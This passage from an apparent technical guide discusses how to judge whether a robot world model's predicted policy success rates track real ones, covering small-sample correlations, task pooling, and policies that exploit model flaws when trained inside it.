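With three policies, a correlation is very weak evidence that the model's predictions track the real rates. If the predictions were unrelated to the real rates and both were normally distributed, a correlation at least as high as the 0.72 in the worked example would still occur about 24% of the time. The model would also put all three policies in the right order one time in six.

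Adding policies makes the estimated correlation more precise, but slowly. The correlation of 0.86 that Choromanski and colleagues report for the strongest policy is based on four kinds of scene change, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.6 to nearly 1. A correlation of 0.9 over eight policies would have an interval of about 0.53 to 0.98, and *PlayWorld*'s 0.88 over 18 policies has one of 0.69 to 0.95. These intervals assume independent policies, so they are too narrow if several of the policies are checkpoints of one system and behave similarly.

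Pooling tasks can produce a high correlation even when a model ranks policies poorly within each task. Suppose two policies have real success rates of 80% and 90% on an easy task and 10% and 20% on a hard one. A model predicts 90% and 80% on the easy task and 20% and 10% on the hard one. The correlation over all four pairs is 0.96 because the model has learned which task is easier, but it picks the worse policy on both tasks. The correlations reported for DreamTrue and by Scardecchia and Yang both pool tasks. A developer choosing a policy for one task needs the ranking within that task, and can average the within-task results afterwards.

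Policies of very different strength are also easier to rank than two similar checkpoints, but developers most often have to choose between similar checkpoints. A tester can separately report how often the model correctly orders pairs whose real success rates differ by less than, say, 10 points. Measuring such small differences takes many more real runs per policy.

### Policies optimized against the same model

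Agreement on a set of given policies gives no information about actions that none of them takes, and an optimizer may find those. Suppose a world model has a flaw that makes a block stick to the gripper whenever the gripper closes right beside it. Three given policies do this by accident in 5% of episodes, so the model overrates each of them by 5 points. A developer then trains the third policy further inside the model:

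| Policy | Real rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Given policy 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Given policy 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Given policy 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Policy 3 after 100 updates | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Policy 3 after 500 updates | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Policy 3 after 2,000 updates | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The correlation is 1 for the given policies and −0.98 for the trained ones. Over all six policies it is 0.54, which suggests a mediocre model and obscures the difference between the two groups.

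The 18 policies behind *PlayWorld*'s correlation of 0.88 had all learned from demonstrations. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning inside the world model, starting from policies trained on fewer than ten demonstrations, and success on real robots rose by up to 65%. Training in a model built from human demonstrations instead helped less, and it could lower real success when the policy exploited failures that the model showed as successes.

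Some policies exploited the model by learning actions that made no sense in reality and scored well only in the model. These policies often still worked on the robot, possibly because the situations that triggered those actions never came up there. Yin and colleagues also saw real success fall when training went on too long. They recommend stopping early based on real runs, or keeping the policy close to the one it started from.

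A test of whether agreement survives optimization could go like this:

1. Measure the given policies in the model and on the robot, and fit a line to the predicted and real rates.
2. Train one or more of them in the model, and run saved checkpoints in the model and on the robot, as in the earlier test of policies trained inside a model.
3. Do the same with policies that improved in some other way, for example with extra demonstrations.
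4. Compute the correlation and the gap separately for the given, the model-trained and the otherwise improved policies.

Step 3 is needed because a model may be inaccurate for strong policies in general, perhaps because its recordings contain few of them. If the policies improved by other means lie on the line from step 1 and the model-trained ones lie above it, optimizing against the model probably caused the gap. The gap should then grow with the amount of training.

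A milder version of the same problem arises even when nobody trains a policy in the model. A developer who uses the model every week to decide which checkpoint, dataset or learning rate to keep is also selecting for policies that it overrates. The original comparison gradually stops applying to the policies in use, so the developer has to repeat it periodically with the policies the model picked.
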